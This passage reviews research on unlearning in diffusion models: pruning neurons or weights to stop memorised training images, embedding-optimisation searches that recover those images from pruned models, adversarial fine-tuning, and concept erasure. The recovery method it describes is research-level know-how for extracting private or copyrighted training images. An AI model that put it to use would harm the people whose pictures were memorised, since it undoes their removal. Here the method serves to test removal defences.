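The developer also has to define the sources before training, and Ghosal and colleagues have no solution for unlearning requests that don't match those sources. This can make private data hard to remove. If a person's home address appears in several articles, the model may store it in the backbone with other shared knowledge, and switching off any one article's sinks would then leave it intact.

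## Memorised images in diffusion models

Image generators can also memorise training examples, and researchers have tried to remove the memorised images by deleting a few neurons or weights. A text-to-image diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, engineers add random noise to an image, and the model predicts that noise from the noisy image and its caption:

loss = ‖added noise − predicted noise‖²

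The model receives the caption as a text embedding, a set of vectors computed by a separate text encoder. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step, often for a total of 50 steps. The same prompt normally produces a different image if the starting noise is different.

In verbatim memorisation, a caption from the training data produces a near-exact copy of its image, whatever the starting noise. In template memorisation, the model copies only part of the image, such as the shape of a phone case but not its pattern. Either can expose private or copyrighted pictures. Researchers usually test on Stable Diffusion v1.4, an older open model, because they have a list of 500 prompts that it memorised. Developers of later models removed more of the duplicate training images that encourage memorisation.

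### Finding a few neurons or weights

In 2024, two groups reported that memorised images depend on very few components. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, searched the cross-attention layers, through which the text influences the image. For each neuron in these layers' value matrices, their method NeMo measures how unusual its activation is on a memorised prompt:

z = (activation on this prompt − average activation) / standard deviation

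The average and standard deviation used to calculate z come from ordinary prompts. NeMo switches off every neuron with a z above 5 or below −5, then lowers this threshold in steps of 0.25 until the prompt no longer seems memorised. At each step it also switches off the most active neurons in each layer. To detect memorisation quickly, it compares the model's first noise predictions from different starting noise, because these predictions are unusually similar for memorised prompts.

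NeMo then switches the candidate neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and keeps on its list only those that bring back the memorised image. The other candidates stay off during each test, so this can detect backup neurons that removing single neurons from an intact model would miss. In the max(a, b) example, both parts would stay on the list, because restoring either one restores the output.

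For verbatim images, NeMo selected a median of 4 neurons, and 28 of the images depended on a single neuron. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the typical similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, where 1 means identical. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left the similarity at 0.80.

Image quality on ordinary captions hardly changed even with 750 neurons turned off. But two neurons accounted for 17 percent of the prompts that reproduced training images verbatim, and Hintersdorf and colleagues associate one with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers. Average quality over varied captions could hide damage to such narrow groups of images.

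Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, used Wanda scores instead. In the second part of each feed-forward layer, they found the 1 percent of each neuron's incoming weights that scored highest on memorised prompts, and selected those that also scored higher on these prompts than on an empty prompt. They combined the selections from several early denoising steps and deleted those weights. Deleting weights chosen using 10 memorised prompts reduced copying on the rest of the 500, and image quality stayed about the same.

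Chavhan and colleagues found that different sets of memorised prompts selected largely the same weights, and concluded that memorisation occupies a compact region of the model. However, an empty prompt is a weak comparison, because weights that respond to any text could also score higher on memorised prompts. Scoring sets of ordinary captions the same way would have shown how much of the overlap was specific to memorisation.

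### Recovering pruned images without retraining

Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Dori*, tested whether pruning had removed the images or only blocked the captions that produced them. The team included several of NeMo's developers. They kept the pruned model's weights fixed and searched for another text embedding that would produce the memorised image. The search uses the training loss on that image but adjusts the embedding y instead of the weights:

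new y = y − η · ∂loss/∂y

The search started from the original caption's embedding and took 50 steps with a step size η of 0.1. It used fresh noise at each step, so the embedding it found had to work from any starting noise. Kowalczuk and colleagues counted an image as reproduced if at least one of ten attempts had a similarity above 0.7. The table gives the share of images reproduced. Its memorised images are the 112 verbatim cases among the 500 prompts.

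| Model and images | Original caption | Optimised embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned, memorised images | 98% | – |
| Pruned with NeMo, memorised images | 20% | 99% |
| Pruned with Wanda, memorised images | 0% | 72% |
| Unpruned, non-memorised images | 0% | 0–2% |

The last row is essential because the search uses the target image and could simply write it into the embedding. An embedding has 59,136 adjustable numbers, more than the 16,384 the model uses to represent a whole image. When Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the search for 1,000 steps on 100 ordinary photographs, it made the model reproduce all of them.

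The search succeeds faster for memorised images than for others. After NeMo pruning, a single step recovered 73 percent of the memorised images. Wanda pruning was harder to undo, with 49 percent recovered after 25 steps. Non-memorised photographs typically needed about 500 steps, and even images the model had generated itself needed about 200. The choice of 50 steps matters because after 150 steps the search also reproduced 25 percent of the non-memorised images.

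This is good evidence that the pruned models retained information about the memorised images. A model trained without those images would be a stricter control, but it would be expensive to train.

The test showed the same weakness in Stable Diffusion v2.0, where the researchers found 32 clearly memorised images. Optimised embeddings raised the share of these images that the model reproduced from 6 to 100 percent after NeMo and from 0 to 53 percent after Wanda.

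Ordinary users are unlikely to find these embeddings, because the search requires the model's weights and a copy of the image. When Kowalczuk and colleagues tried an existing method that searches for actual text prompts, it recovered none of the pruned images. Pruning is therefore a useful first layer of protection, but it isn't enough for a developer who has to delete an image before releasing the weights.

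### Whether a memorised image has a location

Kowalczuk and colleagues argue that pruning fails because no small set of weights holds a memorised image. They present evidence from embeddings, activations and the weights that the two methods select.

Searches for embeddings that trigger one memorised image started from 100 random points. Every search succeeded, and the resulting embeddings were even further apart than the starting points. Much of this spread comes from the choice of starting points, because each embedding stayed close to where its search began. Even so, there seems to be an embedding that triggers the image near almost any point, so blocking the original caption leaves many other ways to produce the image.

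In the layers that NeMo and Wanda score, the activations from these 100 embeddings for a single image varied about as much as those from 100 prompts for different memorised images. In Wanda's layers, the activations for the single image varied slightly less.

For NeMo, this adds little to the evidence from embeddings. The value activations are the text embedding multiplied by a matrix, so widely spread embeddings will usually give widely spread activations. In some layers that process the image more directly, activations were noticeably more alike for the single image than for different images, so some regularity may exist outside the layers that the two methods prune.

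The most direct evidence comes from the weights selected for pruning. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran two pruning methods, Wanda and NeMo, on each embedding. For each method, they measured the overlap between the selections for different embeddings as the number of weights in both selections divided by the number in either. Wanda's overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo's was about 0.6 in the first layer, where it found most of its neurons. NeMo's overlap was higher in later layers, mainly because it often selected nothing there, which counted as perfect agreement.

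These overlaps are far above chance, since two random selections of 1 percent of the weights would overlap by about 0.005. But selections for the same image overlapped no more than selections for different images. The methods therefore seem to find weights that many memorised images share, rather than weights specific to one image. This fits the overlap that Chavhan and colleagues found, so the two groups disagree more about interpretation than about data.

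The evidence is strong that activations on one caption can't identify all the weights that need to change. It is weaker for the broader claim that memorisation has no location, because both methods may choose weights badly. Hintersdorf and colleagues had already suggested that the neurons they identified trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out. If so, removing those neurons would leave the image recoverable in another way.

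### What stronger pruning costs

Deleting more weights with Wanda eventually prevented recovery. The table includes the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and the unpruned model scored 14.44.

| Share of weights deleted | Memorised images recovered | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72–73% | 16.86 |
| 2% | 54% | 18.17 |
| 3% | 32% | 20.37 |
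| 5% | 8% | 25.53 |
| 10% | 1% | 37.34 |

The damage at 10 percent was especially clear on paraphrases of the memorised captions, where the images matched the prompts less well and differed greatly from the unpruned model's. Kowalczuk and colleagues explain that the deleted weights also helped draw ordinary content in the memorised pictures, such as a woman. They did not compare this with deleting a random 10 percent, so part of the lower recovery may come from general damage to the model.

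Repeating NeMo did not prevent the memorised images from being recovered. Each round consisted of a search for new embeddings, followed by pruning the neurons that NeMo found for them. By the fourth round, pruning completely blocked the latest embeddings, but the next search recovered 99 percent of the images again.

### Fine-tuning all the weights

The alternative that Kowalczuk and colleagues propose is adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the model against the embeddings that recover memorised images. They first use a NeMo-pruned model to generate substitutes with similar content but different details. They then search for embeddings that reproduce the original image and train all of the diffusion model's weights to produce the substitutes instead:

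total loss = loss on substitutes, given the recovered embeddings + loss on ordinary images, given their captions

The second term protects general image quality. Training repeats the search in each pass through the memorised images, so it covers many different embeddings.

After five passes, the original captions reproduced none of the verbatim-memorised images and optimised embeddings reproduced 2 percent. FID improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61. The method also worked on template memorisation. Optimised embeddings reproduced the foreground of 7 percent of template-memorised images, compared with 35 percent after NeMo and 24 percent after Wanda. The rate for non-memorised images was also 7 percent.

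A longer search, with 100 steps from random starting points, recovered 29 percent of the verbatim images from the fine-tuned model, which suggests that the removal was incomplete. The rate for non-memorised images after 100 steps was 8 percent, although those searches started from captions. When fine-tuning also used 100 steps, the recovery rate for verbatim images fell to 5 percent.

FID also missed some loss of quality. Kowalczuk and colleagues used PickScore, a model trained to predict human preferences, to rank images from five versions of the model, with 1 as the best rank:

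| Version | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.61 |
| Fine-tuned, then trained on ordinary images | 2.74 |
| NeMo | 2.97 |
| Fine-tuned | 3.19 |
| Wanda | 3.49 |

Adversarial fine-tuning therefore harmed quality more than NeMo did on this measure. A further training pass over 80,000 non-memorised images restored most of the lost quality, and the share of memorised images that the search could recover stayed at 3 percent. This pass was also a mild test of whether the model would relearn the removed images, though training on pictures that closely resemble them would be a harder one.

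Fine-tuning takes more computation than pruning, though the amount is modest for a developer. It would take a little over two hours on one high-end graphics processor for 112 images, according to the researchers' formula. The developer also has to know which images the model has memorised.

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that reliable removal requires changes throughout the model, partly because fine-tuning with low-rank adapters failed. But such adapters restrict how each weight matrix can change, so their failure doesn't show that training must change the whole model. Training a random subset of the weights without that restriction would be a better test. In language models, Lee and colleagues found that training a random tenth of the value vectors worked about as well as training the tenth that held the facts.

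A company that hosts a model can also reduce copying by changing how the model handles text. Stable Diffusion's text encoder pads the unused positions after a prompt. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) reports that these padding vectors are nearly identical to the vector marking the end of the prompt. The image model uses all the padding vectors, which amplifies the end vector's influence and encourages copying. Another method, in *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), intervenes while the model generates an image and may leave memorised information in the weights. Neither approach gives lasting protection once a developer releases the weights, because users can switch it off.

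### Removing a concept from an image model

Removing an image and removing a concept have different goals. A developer who removes a copyrighted photograph of a car still wants the model to draw cars, whereas removing the concept of a car should stop the model from drawing any.

Methods designed to remove concepts worked poorly on single images. Kowalczuk and colleagues applied ESD, which fine-tunes a model to steer away from a concept, to the memorised prompts. The model then reproduced 11 percent of the images when given the original captions, but 98 percent when given optimised embeddings.

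*ConceptPrune* (2024) removes a whole concept from Stable Diffusion v1.5 by scoring weights in the feed-forward layers on prompts with and without the concept, then deleting those most associated with it. *Roots Beneath the Cut* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used this method to remove 12 kinds of object, one at a time, including churches, parachutes and school buses. An image classifier recognised the target object in 93 percent of pictures before pruning and 8 percent afterwards. For objects that the model was supposed to keep, recognition also fell, from 93 to 80 percent.

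Zhang and colleagues also raised recognition of the removed objects to 54 percent using only the pruned model's weights, without new data or retraining. Unlike the search for embeddings, this recovery can't have copied information from a target image.

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) report in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that fine-tuning, even on unrelated images, can also bring back concepts erased by methods that don't use pruning. To try to stop this, they add a short hardening step after the erasure, with weight updates that avoid directions linked to concepts the model should keep. The step prevented the return of artistic styles but only delayed the return of objects.

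Some newer methods use attribution to choose what to retrain instead of what to delete. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, found that the neurons associated with a concept change at every step of fine-tuning. A selection made at the start soon becomes outdated, so they recompute the scores during training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, choose larger components to fine-tune by comparing each component's responses to a concept prompt and to empty text. Across five kinds of attack, erased concepts returned less often on average with this method than with the other erasure methods they tested.
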